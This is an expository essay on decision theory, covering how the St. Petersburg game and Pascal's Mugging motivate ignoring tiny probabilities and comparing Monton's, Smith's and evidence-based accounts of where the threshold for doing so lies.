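# Choosing one's own threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities

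## Why ignore a tiny probability, and who decides how tiny

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcomes of one's options are uncertain. Its standard advice is to weigh every possible outcome in proportion to its probability, however unlikely it is. Since the eighteenth century, a minority has held that a rational agent should, or at least may, treat a probability as zero once it is small enough. This is called probability discounting, and the probability below which an agent ignores a possibility is the threshold. Anyone who accepts probability discounting must explain where the threshold lies. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton gave the unusual answer that each person sets their own, within reason.

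### Expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how good or preferable an outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

A farmer can sell her crop today at a price worth 50 units of utility, or wait a month. There is a 0.6 probability that the price will rise and the crop will bring her 100 units, and a 0.4 probability that it will fall and bring her 10. The expected utility of waiting is (0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 10) = 64, which is more than 50, so she should wait. In general, the expected utility of an option X is EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), where p(o) is the probability of outcome o under X and u(o) is the utility of o. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this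 the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and counts unbounded value among four major challenges to it.

One argument for maximising expected utility appeals to the long run. If the farmer faces the same gamble season after season, her average result will almost certainly settle near 64, so waiting is almost certainly the better policy. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that this argument depends on which gambles come up. If a gamble succeeds only once in a billion billion tries, someone who takes it all their life will almost certainly gain nothing, and the same reasoning then tells against maximising expected utility. The other main argument starts from axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey four conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. One of these, Independence, requires that if you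 prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third gamble. Probability discounting violates Independence, which leads to a problem discussed later.

### Where the sum goes wrong

The trouble starts when utilities have no upper limit. In a letter of 9 September 1713 to the mathematician Montmort, which appears in English in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Nicolaus Bernoulli asked what a player should expect from a game whose prizes run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, depending on how many throws of a die it takes to get a six. Gabriel Cramer simplified the game in 1728, and the coin version is the one that everybody now discusses. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on flip n, the player wins 2^n dollars. The probability of stopping at flip n is 1/2^n, so the expected value is

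(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Every term adds 1 and there are infinitely many terms, so the sum is infinite. A player who maximises expected money should therefore give up any finite sum to play one round of a game that pays four dollars or less three times out of four. Nicolaus thought no sensible person would give even 20 coins. The result is also close to a contradiction because, as Barrett (2024) observes in *In Defence of Moderation*, it makes the game worth more than any prize it could pay.

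Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli, in a 1738 paper translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), replied that money is the wrong measure. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, so the expected utility of the game is finite even though the expected money is not. This works for dollars, but not for days of life or anything else that is worth just as much when one already has a lot of it. Nor is it a general solution, because Karl Menger showed in 1934 that for any utility scale without a ceiling, one can make the prizes grow fast enough that the expected utility is infinite again.

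The problem also arises with large finite numbers, as in Pascal's Mugging, a case that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in a 2007 blog post and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009. In the dialogue, a stranger stops Pascal, claims to be an Operator from the Seventh Dimension, and promises him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for ten livres. Pascal thinks this is nonsense, but suppose he gives it a probability of one in a quadrillion. The expected gain is still a thousand happy days, which is a bargain for ten livres. If he lowers the probability, the stranger can promise more days.

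One objection is that the probability should fall as the promise grows. Peter Baumann argues that it should fall faster than the utility rises. Robin Hanson argues more specifically that when very many people exist, they cannot all control one another's fates, so the probability that one person controls the fate of N people should be reduced in proportion to N. Kosonen answers that this does little against a stranger who offers to lengthen the victim's own life, since it is unsurprising for people to have unusual influence over their own futures. The objection also requires Pascal's probabilities to keep shrinking at exactly the right rate, however large the promise becomes, and it is not obvious that an honest assessment of the evidence will always support this.

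Barrett gives a moral version of the problem. A donor can give to an anti-malaria charity and save a thousand happy lives for certain, or fund research into a mythical substance that has a 10^-18 probability of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, a million times that of the charity, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Fanaticism, the general view that favors the research, holds that any sure finite good is worse than a tiny probability, however small, of a large enough finite good. Most people recoil from this view, although it has able defenders.

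The orthodox solution is to put an upper limit on utility. If no outcome can be worth more than some fixed amount, then a small enough probability of even the best outcome cannot outweigh a decent outcome that is certain. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms for expected utility require such a limit anyway. The drawback is that near the limit, further happy lives add almost no utility, so saving some very large number of people for certain is better than saving any number, however large, with a probability just below one.

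### Rounding down to zero

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own solution to the Petersburg paradox changed how the probabilities were treated, not the prizes. He wrote in 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even where they contribute a great deal to the expectation. His uncle Jacob had laid the basis for this by calling something morally certain if its probability is so close to full certainty that nobody can perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is only as large as that difference. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010) presents this as a condition of scientific knowledge, since evidence never gives complete certainty and somebody has to decide what level is close enough.

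Monton revived the proposal in 2019 under the name Nicolausian discounting. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) quotes it as saying that when possibilities are very unlikely, "we should discount those probabilities down to zero". The agent then maximises expected utility. Nicholas Smith had defended a weaker claim in 2014, that a rational agent may discount in this way but need not. Someone who discounts gives the mugger nothing if their threshold is above the probability that he is telling the truth.

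The simplest way to ignore tiny probabilities is naive discounting, in which the agent removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, and maximises expected utility over what is left. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, only the first nine prizes of the St. Petersburg game count, and the game is worth about $9. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, call this formulation fatally flawed, because the verdict depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion and someone offers you a year of happy life for certain. Described as one outcome, the offer has probability 1 and counts in full. Described as a trillion slightly different happy years, each with a probability of one in a trillion, it consists entirely of outcomes below the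 threshold, so naive discounting ignores the whole offer.

Grouping outcomes that the agent values equally does not fix naive discounting when the outcomes differ in value. Pruss imagines a game that pays a whole number of dollars drawn at random from −1 up to some very large N. The game is plainly worth playing, but each payoff is too improbable to count on its own. Stopping once the total probability ignored reaches the threshold does not help either, because naive discounting does not specify whether to ignore the losses, the big wins or the middle payoffs first. Kosonen's simpler objection is that naive discounting makes a free ticket with a below-threshold chance of $1,000,000 exactly as good as no ticket.

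Beckstead and Thomas propose tail discounting as the repair. The agent ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the right tail if the probability of doing at least that well is no greater than the threshold, and in the left tail if the same is true of doing that badly or worse. The agent ignores both tails and compares options by the expected value of the rest, looking at the tails only to break a tie. Redescription then makes almost no difference. If you split the happy year into a trillion variants, the agent ignores about a thousand of them at each end and keeps the others. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the St. Petersburg game is valued at about $10, because the probability of winning at least 2^11 dollars is 1 in 1,024 and the agent ignores all prizes of that size or larger. The agent prefers the free ticket to no ticket because of the tie-break. Pruss's own amendment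 is similar, but it divides the threshold between the two tails and replaces extreme values with the nearest ordinary one instead of ignoring them.

Tail discounting also has odd results. Barrett supposes that, whatever the donor does, there is already a 0.01 probability of 10^27 happy lives. The probability of an outcome that good is then well above any plausible threshold, so the extra 10^-18 from the research counts again, and she should fund it. Barrett prefers to apply the threshold to the difference that a choice makes, which again favors the charity. Tail discounting is still the version to keep in mind in what follows, because naive discounting makes the choice of a threshold pointless. Whatever threshold an agent chooses, outcomes can be described in enough detail that their probabilities fall below it.

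### Four answers about the threshold

The choice of threshold matters a good deal. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that an agent who ignores improbable states of the world becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same small risk. People have also proposed very different thresholds. The naturalist Buffon put his at 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, and Monton puts his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is smaller by a factor of some 200 billion. Suppose two people agree on every fact and care equally about every life, but one uses Buffon's threshold and the other uses Monton's. They must choose between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten trillion. The first ignores the chance and saves the thousand, while the second values the chance at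 an expected ten thousand lives and takes it.

On Monton's view, two people with the same evidence and the same values can use different thresholds without either making a mistake, because several thresholds are open to a rational agent. This view is permissivism about thresholds, and the set of thresholds open to a rational agent is the permitted range. Thequalification "within reason" limits that range, which excludes, for example, ignoring every probability below one half.

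A rival view is that the agent's situation fixes the threshold. Smith allows that the threshold may differ from one situation to another. Taken strictly, this view implies uniqueness about thresholds, meaning that an agent's evidence and situation leave only one rational threshold, so if Buffon and Monton are in the same situation, at least one of them is wrong.

Other philosophers have suggested that the boundary is the same for everybody but vague. No particular number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but some people are clearly bald. Similarly, some probabilities would be clearly negligible and others clearly not, with no sharp point in between. Buffon's and Monton's thresholds would then both be more precise than is justified, and one of them may also be far too high or too low.

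The remaining answer is that there should be no threshold. Defenders of fanaticism hold this view, as do those who keep expected utility theory but put an upper limit on utility. *Expected Utility Maximization* defends the feature of the theory that discounters find hardest to accept, which is that it can recommend options that will predictably lose.

Permissivism lets the agent choose her threshold, which makes it different from the view that her situation fixes it. The two are easy to confuse because on both views the right threshold may differ from person to person. A glasses prescription also differs from person to person, but the wearer does not choose it. An optician measures it, and either of them can get it wrong. Similarly, a threshold could depend on facts the agent doesn't get to choose, such as how much she stands to lose or how often she will face such gambles.

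Kosonen reports Monton's position in two ways. In one place, it is that no single objective threshold holds for everybody, which is compatible with each person's threshold being fixed by her situation. In another, it is the stronger claim that each individual decides where the threshold is. If an agent chooses her threshold, she could move it within the permitted range while nothing else about her or her circumstances changed, and be as rational afterwards as before. If her situation fixes it, she would have been wrong either before the move or after it. Kosonen finds the freedom to choose reasonable enough for a person's own preferences, but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospects are really better or worse.

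## The view that each agent may set a threshold within reason

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility in cases like the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's Mugging will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" when they had no need to. He concludes that nobody should maximise expected utility and that everybody should discount small probabilities, but that how small a probability must be to be discounted is "subjective within reason". Philosophers tend to cite him together with Smith, which obscures the fact that Smith only permits discounting and so leaves the agent to decide whether to discount at all.

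### The argument from ruin

Suppose a woman has savings of $1,000,000, and each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. Since the expected value of the St. Petersburg game is infinite, she should pay all her savings to play one round if that is the price. Half the time, the first flip lands heads and she wins only $2. To win back her money, she needs nineteen tails in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 524,288, because the smallest prize that covers her payment is $1,048,576.

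She can end up close to death if she gambles with days of life. Say she has 10,000 days left, about 27 years, and must give up 9,999 of them to play a round. The prizes are now 2 days, 4 days, 8 days and so on. Three times out of four she wins four days or fewer, which leaves her at most five days to live, and her chance of ending up with more days than she started with is 1 in 8,192. By the standard calculation, the gamble still has infinite expected value.

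Kosonen does the same with a whole planet in a dialogue called "Pascal's Hell". Satan offers to flip a heavily biased coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years, after which he returns with the same offer. If it lands heads, he creates a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). If humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the probability that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex. Accepting them all therefore has an expected gain of a thousand happy planets, but almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture. Pascal is delighted, and he accepts again when Satan lowers the odds and raises the prize. The coin lands tails, and Pascal says he "made the right choice, given the information I had".

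A defender of expected utility ought to say this, and it is partly right, since a bad result does not show that a choice was bad. But Monton's argument does not rely on hindsight. Pascal could see before the flip that he was almost certain to bring about fifty years of agony, and he could have refused.

A better reply to Monton's argument from ruin uses insurance. Suppose a homeowner pays $300 a year to insure her house against a fire that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. She knows she will almost certainly get nothing for this year's premium, but nobody thinks she is foolish. An argument against every choice that will probably lose would count against her too. So Monton's argument can apply only where the chance of gaining is much smaller than the homeowner's chance of a fire. The argument doesn't supply a threshold, so somebody has to decide how much smaller the chance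 must be.

### Why change the probabilities and not the utilities

An upper limit on utility would also protect the woman's savings, so it does not yet follow that anyone should discount probabilities. Barrett, who cites Monton and Kosonen on this point, thinks such a limit is implausible when the aim is to promote moral value. If happy lives are valuable, it seems arbitrary to count the next one for less than the one before. It is harder still to believe that one more life of suffering matters less because there are already many.

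One can try to avoid this by separating value from utility. The agent agrees that every life has the same value, but the weight she gives to additional lives in her decisions shrinks towards zero. Barrett replies with a counterexample. Suppose the agent almost certainly lives in a big world of 10^10 people, but there is a probability of 10^-18 that she is the only person in a small world. One option adds 10^60 happy lives if the world is big. The other adds a single happy life if the world is small. If the utility of 10^10 lives is already close enough to its limit, adding 10^60 more brings almost no further utility, so the agent gives up a near certainty of an enormous benefit for a tiny probability of a tiny one.

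An agent who ignores probabilities of 10^-18 avoids this problem, because she disregards the small world and adds the 10^60 lives. This gives discounting an advantage over a limit, but only if the limit is low enough for 10^10 lives to come near it. Someone who sets the limit much higher also avoids the problem in this case, but has to make larger sacrifices for smaller probabilities.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton's discounting applies "regardless of the utilities associated with those possibilities". He needs this condition so that the mugger gains nothing by promising more. If the threshold dropped as the prize grew, a one-in-a-trillion chance might be negligible for a prize of a thousand days of life but not for a prize of a trillion years. The mugger would then only have to keep raising his promise until the probability counted.

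The same clause produces the hardest cases for the view. Suppose a man will die tonight unless a pill saves him, and the pill works with a probability of 10^-16. If the pill is free, he may as well take it, and the tie-break in tail discounting lets him. But if it costs a dollar that he would otherwise leave to his daughter, there is no tie, and he has to keep the dollar. Perhaps that is right, since the pill will almost certainly not work. But he would also have to keep the dollar if the pill offered ten thousand years of happy life, and some people will feel that the higher stakes should make a difference.

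### What "within reason" has to exclude

Many thresholds would protect the woman in the first example. She will pay only a few dollars for the game whether she ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 or only those below 1 in a billion. The argument from ruin gives her no reason to prefer one of these thresholds to the other. This lends some support to permissivism about thresholds but doesn't prove it, because another argument might give her such a reason.

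Monton sets his own threshold at 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16, but does not think others must adopt it. According to Barrett, people who discount tiny probabilities usually choose a threshold by consulting their intuitions about cases. One way to do this is to ask how much the St. Petersburg game is worth and then find the threshold that gives that answer. Barrett mentions Monton's figure when discussing this method.

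If agents may choose a threshold only within reason, some thresholds must be unreasonable. The purpose of discounting suggests both an upper and a lower limit on the choice.

A threshold is too high if it makes an agent careless about dangers that will probably harm her eventually. Suppose someone makes 100 decisions a day for 80 years, or about 2.9 million decisions, and each carries a risk of disaster just below her threshold. If she uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, she ignores every one of these risks and can expect about 290 disasters. With Monton's threshold, the probability of any disaster in her lifetime is about 1 in 700 million. Most real decisions carry no such risk, but Monton's threshold is not too high on this ground even if they all do, whereas Buffon's is safe only for someone who rarely faces risks of that size.

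A threshold is too low if it fails to prevent the ruin that motivated discounting. With a threshold of 10^-300, the St. Petersburg game is worth nearly $1,000, which is a lot to pay for a game that usually returns a few dollars. That threshold is also far too low to deal with most Pascal's muggers.

Even Monton's own threshold does not let Pascal refuse the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of one in a quadrillion, which is twice Monton's threshold, so the possibility counts in full and Pascal has to pay.

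Pascal could avoid this result in two ways. He might decide that one in a quadrillion was far too high a probability for a stranger's story about the Seventh Dimension. This is plausible, but then his protection depends as much on how he assesses the evidence as on his threshold. Alternatively, he could use a higher threshold, which Monton's view allows within the permitted range. Whether a threshold protects an agent therefore depends on the probabilities she assigns. Someone who gives wild stories a probability of one in a million needs a much higher threshold than someone who gives them 10^-30, and it is not obvious that both thresholds would be reasonable for both people.

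### Smith's permission

Smith set out his principle, which he named Rationally Negligible Probabilities, in the journal *Mind* in 2014. The principle is, in substance, that for any gamble in any decision problem faced by any agent, there is some probability greater than zero such that the agent can reach a fully rational decision without considering outcomes less probable than that.

Smith's principle claims only that each gamble has a suitable threshold, which is much weaker than claiming that one threshold suits all gambles. The threshold may vary with the gamble, the decision in which it appears and the agent who faces it. This helps Smith with a lottery that has a million tickets, one of which is sure to win. An agent with a fixed threshold of 1 in 500,000 would ignore every ticket's chance of winning, and so ignore the certainty that one of them will win. Smith can say that the right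 threshold for this lottery is lower than one in a million.

Smith argues that practical norms have tolerances. If you ask a carpenter for a shelf two metres long and he brings one that is a fraction of a millimetre out, he has still done what you asked, because nobody can cut wood to infinite precision and nobody needs him to. Smith thinks the norms of decision theory work the same way. One of them is that an agent should ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Since this norm involves an exact number, following it in practice must allow some margin around it, and as no probability is below zero, the margin lies entirely above it. An agent who ignores an outcome with a probability just above zero has therefore followed the norm as closely as anyone can reasonably demand.

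The analogy with carpentry is weakest when the prizes are very large, which is where Smith most needs it. A small error in a shelf does no harm because its effects are small too. An error of 10^-18 in a probability is harmless when the prize is a new car, but it amounts to a billion expected lives in Barrett's example of the mythical substance. A carpenter whose errors could have effects on that scale would have to work to a far finer tolerance, and with unlimited prizes no tolerance would be fine enough. Smith could answer that this objection measures the error by expected value and so assumes the theory under dispute. That seems a fair reply, but it also means that the tolerance argument will not persuade anyone who already thinks expected value is the right measure of what matters in a decision.

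The principle also falls short of the use people want to make of it. Any gamble with a finite number of possible outcomes has a least probable outcome, and if the threshold is below that outcome's probability, the agent satisfies the principle without ignoring anything. Pascal's Mugging has only two outcomes that matter: either the mugger delivers or he doesn't. A threshold of 10^-100 therefore satisfies the principle without letting Pascal refuse. The principle by itself makes a difference only in gambles like the St. Petersburg game, which have infinitely many outcomes of ever smaller probability. There, any positive threshold removes all but finitely many prizes and gives the game a finite price. To let Pascal refuse the mugger, Smith also needs the tolerance for that decision to be fairly large, and the argument that infinite precision is too much to ask establishes little about the tolerance's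 size.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek imagines a shifty man who asks for pocket change and promises a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. Kaczmarek proposes that agents coming to a fully rational decision "may ignore outlandish possibilities". Like Smith's view, this is a permission, but it is not obvious that a numerical threshold can capture outlandishness. Winning a fair lottery with a quadrillion tickets is as improbable as Pascal takes the mugger's promise to be, yet it is not outlandish, since somebody has to win.

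*An offer you can't refuse*, a thesis on the exploitation of utility maximisers, goes further than Smith. It argues that anyone who follows standard decision theory will reorder their preferences when offered the right kind of gamble, that Smith's theory is immune to this, and that agents should therefore adopt it. The immunity is only to this form of exploitation, and agents who discount are open to others. Still, the argument turns the permission to discount into something close to a requirement, since it is odd to tell people they may choose either way if discounting would protect them from being exploited in this way.

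### Must one discount, or may one?

Monton's and Smith's views can each be described as permitting a range of thresholds. On Smith's principle, an agent who may ignore all probabilities below one in a billion may presumably also choose to ignore only those below one in a trillion. She may even ignore none. So Smith's range runs from zero up to whatever the tolerance is in her case. Monton's range starts somewhere above zero, because an agent whose threshold is zero maximises expected utility, and he thinks nobody should do that.

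Suppose three donors face Barrett's choice between the anti-malaria charity and the research, which has a 10^-18 chance of success. Ana uses Monton's threshold of 5 × 10^-16, so she ignores that chance and gives to the charity. Ben does not discount at all and funds the research. Chloe uses a threshold of 10^-20, so she also funds the research. Monton would call Ana rational and Ben irrational, and his verdict on Chloe would depend on whether 10^-20 is within reason. Smith would not fault Ben or Chloe, and would not fault Ana either, provided that the tolerance for her decision is above 10^-18.

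Ben and Chloe are a difficult case for Monton because they have the same evidence and values, make the same choice, and are equally certain to achieve nothing. If Chloe's threshold is within the permitted range, Ben's mistake must lie in his general policy rather than in this choice. That policy would have him make the same choice at 10^-30 and at 10^-300, where Chloe would stop. If Chloe's threshold is outside the range, Monton can criticise both of them for the same thing, but the range then has to be narrow enough to exclude her. The more freedom he gives people to choose their thresholds, the less he can use the argument from ruin to criticise any particular reckless choice.

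Smith's principle permits people to ignore tiny probabilities but does not require them to. A woman who stakes her life savings on one round of the St. Petersburg game, having considered every outcome and found the game infinitely valuable, is therefore not irrational by his principle. That is acceptable if the aim is only to defend people who refuse such gambles against the charge of irrationality. But it does not explain why staking everything seems so foolish, and most people who find the game paradoxical want that explained.

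Monton's and Smith's arguments support different conclusions. Monton argues that people who fail to discount needlessly ruin themselves, which, if true, is a reason for everybody to discount. Smith argues that precision has limits, which, if true, excuses an agent for rounding down but gives her no reason to do it. Monton's argument therefore has to establish more, and it is open to a reply that Smith's avoids, namely that someone who cares enough about the remote prize has not ruined herself needlessly.

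Smith's principle also does not specify who sets the threshold. It guarantees that some threshold exists for each agent and decision, but the agent's circumstances could determine how high it may go, much as the purpose of a shelf determines how accurate the cut must be. In 2016 Smith defended the principle in a reply to the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who had objected to the risks it allows. Smith clearly lets the agent choose whether to use the tolerance available to her, but only Monton's view makes the level of the threshold itself a personal matter.

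### How much the choice of threshold changes

The St. Petersburg game makes it seem that people could choose very different thresholds and hardly disagree. If dollars are units of utility, naive discounting values the game at about one dollar for each flip whose probability is at or above the threshold. Naive discounting causes no trouble here because each prize is a single well-defined outcome.

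With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the last flip that counts is the 13th, because 2^13 is 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384. The game is then worth about $13. The French mathematician Condorcet proposed a threshold of 1 in 144,768 in 1785, which gives about $17. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion gives about $50, since 2^50 is about 1.1 quadrillion and 2^51 is about 2.3 quadrillion. Tail discounting adds a dollar in each case. Barrett says Monton's threshold excludes everything after the 46th flip, but this seems to be a slip, because the probabilities of the next four flips are also above the threshold.

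Monton's threshold is far lower than Buffon's, but switching to it less than quadruples the price. Each halving of the threshold means counting one more flip, which adds only one dollar. Raising the price from $50 to $100 would require dividing Monton's threshold by about a quadrillion.

This is reassuring about the game, but it makes the game a poor way to find one's threshold. Suppose you feel that the game is worth between $15 and $25. That fairly definite opinion is compatible with thresholds from about 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 34 million, a factor of 1,024. Nobody's intuitions about the game are likely to be much more precise. A permissivist can take this as a sign that there is nothing more precise to find, while an opponent will say that we need a better way to look.

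The close agreement on price also depends on the prizes doubling with each flip. If the prizes triple instead, so that the player wins 3^n dollars when the first heads comes on flip n, each flip contributes one and a half times as much to the expected value as the one before. The same thresholds then give prices of about $581, $2,953 and $1.9 billion. The table adds two lottery tickets, each with one large prize.

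| Threshold | Prizes double | Prizes triple | 1 in 100,000 chance of $1 billion | 1 in a trillion chance of 10^21 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | $13 | $581 | $0 | $0 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | $17 | $2,953 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 | $1.9 billion | $10,000 | $1 billion |

When a ticket offers a single prize, an agent counts the chance of winning either in full or not at all. An agent who uses Buffon's threshold will therefore pay nothing for some tickets that an agent who uses Monton's would buy for a billion dollars. The same kind of disagreement can arise between any two different thresholds, however close. If the probability of winning lies between them, the agent with the higher threshold will pay nothing for the ticket, while the agent with the lower one will pay any finite price if the prize is large enough.

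## The view that an agent's situation fixes the threshold

An agent who uses Buffon's threshold and one who uses Monton's can disagree by a billion dollars about what the same ticket is worth, even though they have the same evidence and the same values. A permissivist can justify the difference only by pointing to the thresholds they have adopted. Someone who accepts uniqueness about thresholds will say that this isn't good enough, because an agent who ignores a possibility ought to have a reason for ignoring it, and that reason ought to determine how large a probability she may ignore.

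The case for a unique threshold is therefore strongest if some feature of an agent's situation both explains why she may ignore a tiny probability and determines how tiny it must be.

### The risk of dying within a day

Buffon and Condorcet based their thresholds on the risks of everyday life. Buffon put the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within the next 24 hours at about 1 in 10,000. Healthy men of that age don't worry about dying before tomorrow, so he thought that any chance this small should count as zero. Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 is the difference between two daily risks of death, a difference he thought people ignore in practice.

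Mortality figures determine the threshold only after someone has chosen the comparison. If Buffon had asked about the same man's chance of dying in the next hour, the threshold would have been about 1 in 240,000, and if he had asked about the next week, about 1 in 1,400. Choosing a younger man would also have changed the threshold. And if medicine cut the death rate at 56 to a sixth of what it was, the threshold would fall to 1 in 60,000, although it is hard to see why that should affect anyone's view of a lottery ticket.

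Risk managers still use a version of this method. They call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore, and some of them set the threshold by looking at the risks people already run. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, by the philosopher Martin Smith (2022; not the Nicholas Smith who defended the permission to discount), gives the example of a new food additive. These managers would compare the risk of its worst effect with the risk of similar harm from ordinary activities. Critics object that these background risks vary with time and place, and that people do not always ignore them. The second objection is a problem for Buffon because a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 3.6% over a year, and a man who buys life insurance is taking that risk into account.

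A defender of uniqueness could say that each person's threshold should be her own daily risk of death, which she doesn't choose. A grandmother, whose risk is higher, could then ignore larger chances than her granddaughter could when both were considering the same lottery ticket. But age does not seem to be a good reason for their thresholds to differ.

### The limits of the evidence

The quality of an agent's evidence is a more promising candidate. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, begins by separating objective chances from credences. An objective chance is a probability within a model of the world. At a well-run casino, a roulette wheel has an 18 in 38 chance of landing on red. A credence is a degree of confidence, including confidence that a particular model is right. In an unfamiliar casino, a player might have a credence of 0.5 that the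 wheel is fair and 0.5 that it always lands on black. Her probability for red is then (0.5 × 18/38) + (0.5 × 0), or about 0.237, which reflects both the chances within each model and her uncertainty about which model is right.

The St. Petersburg game involves objective chances, because the player knows that the coin is fair. In Pascal's Mugging, the probability of one in a quadrillion is a credence. It only measures how sure Pascal is that the world is not as the mugger describes it, because nobody has a model of the world in which one mugger in a quadrillion tells the truth.

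Rethink Priorities argues that ignoring tiny credences is easier to defend than ignoring tiny chances, because evidence has a limited resolution. Just as two objects that are too close together look like one under a microscope, weather forecasters may be able to tell a 0.1 probability of rain from a 0.3 probability, but not 0.11 from 0.12. If the evidence supports only a range of values, an agent's decisions need not depend on differences within that range. She may treat 0.50001 as 0.5 and, for the same reason, treat 0.00001 as zero.

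An example from Monton shows why this matters for the mugger. Suppose the mugger wants a wallet with a dollar in it and promises a billion dollars in return, and the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he will keep the promise. If the victim refuses, a second mugger might turn up and offer him two billion. Whether he should refuse then depends on whether the probability of the second mugger is above or below one in two billion, and he has no evidence from which to work that out.

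On this account, the agent's evidence sets her threshold. If she cannot use it to distinguish probabilities below one in a million from zero, she may ignore them, whatever threshold she would have liked. Better evidence lowers the threshold. Suppose a new telescope lets astronomers tell that an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth, a chance they previously couldn't distinguish from zero. They now have to consider it. Rethink Priorities also uses this view to answer the complaint that the rules of rational choice should not suddenly change at some probability. The rule is still to maximise expected utility, but below the threshold the agent lacks the information to follow it. Monton thinks that each person's threshold should stay the same across contexts, but on this account it can vary, because evidence about asteroids can be much more precise than evidence about muggers.

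Rethink Priorities concedes that some arbitrariness remains. The victim might be 75% confident that the probability of a second mugger is above 1 in 2 billion, and the account does not determine whether this is enough uncertainty to justify rounding down.

A more serious difficulty is that coarse evidence does not favor zero over other values in the range. Suppose the evidence puts the probability that a missile will stop a killer asteroid somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Launching it is worthwhile if the probability of success exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, so the decision may depend on which value the agent uses. Rounding down to zero seems reckless. Rethink Priorities answers with a proposal by the philosopher Sarah Moss that an agent may act on any credence within her range and may have practical reasons for choosing a particular one. Wasting a missile is much less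 bad than failing to stop an asteroid, so she should act on one of the higher values. When many remote possibilities favor different actions, as with the two muggers, she has no such reason and may round down.

This answer allows much of what uniqueness was supposed to rule out. Two people with the same evidence have the same range, but one may act on zero and the other on the top of the range unless practical reasons decide between them. Zero may also nearly always be available, because many events have a probability of zero in a deterministic model of the world, and anyone who takes such models seriously will often have zero in her range. A footnote in the essay raises the worry that rounding down would then always be permissible, however good or bad the evidence.

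The account is also little help to the woman offered the St. Petersburg game for her life savings. She knows the chances exactly, so she cannot say her evidence is too coarse, although she may doubt that anyone could pay the larger prizes. Rethink Priorities leaves open whether people may ignore small chances whose size they know.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a theory that does apply to known chances and has no threshold for anyone to set. It uses only stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability of reaching some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give an even chance of at least $1, but only the second can pay $2, so the second dominates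 the first even though the first does better when the coin lands heads. Tarsney holds that an agent may choose any option that no other option dominates.

This seems far too permissive. Tarsney imagines that Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, can have either 100 happy years for certain or a 0.1 probability of 1,500 happy years. The gamble has the higher expected value, but neither option dominates, so he may choose either. Now suppose a box will also add a random number of happy or unhappy years to his life, whatever he chooses. The number is equally likely to be positive or negative, and there is an even chance that it will be more than 10,000 in one direction or the other. The table gives his probability of reaching various totals.

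| Total happy years | Certain 100, no box | Gamble, no box | Certain 100, with box | Gamble, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0 | 100% | 100% | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| At least 100 | 100% | 10% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| At least 1,500 | 0% | 10% | 45.6% | 45.7% |

Without the box, the certain option gives him a better chance of 100 years and the gamble gives him a better chance of 1,500. With the box, the gamble is slightly better at every level, including those the table leaves out, so he has to take it. Without the box, he could defend the certain option by saying that it guarantees him 100 happy years, but the box removes that guarantee.

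Tarsney thinks that anyone who cares about the total amount of value in the world is in Methuselah's position. Such an agent has very little idea how many sentient beings there are or how well their lives go, and this is the agent's background uncertainty. If it is large enough, and totals do not become improbable too quickly as they get more extreme, stochastic dominance usually requires the agent to maximise expected value.

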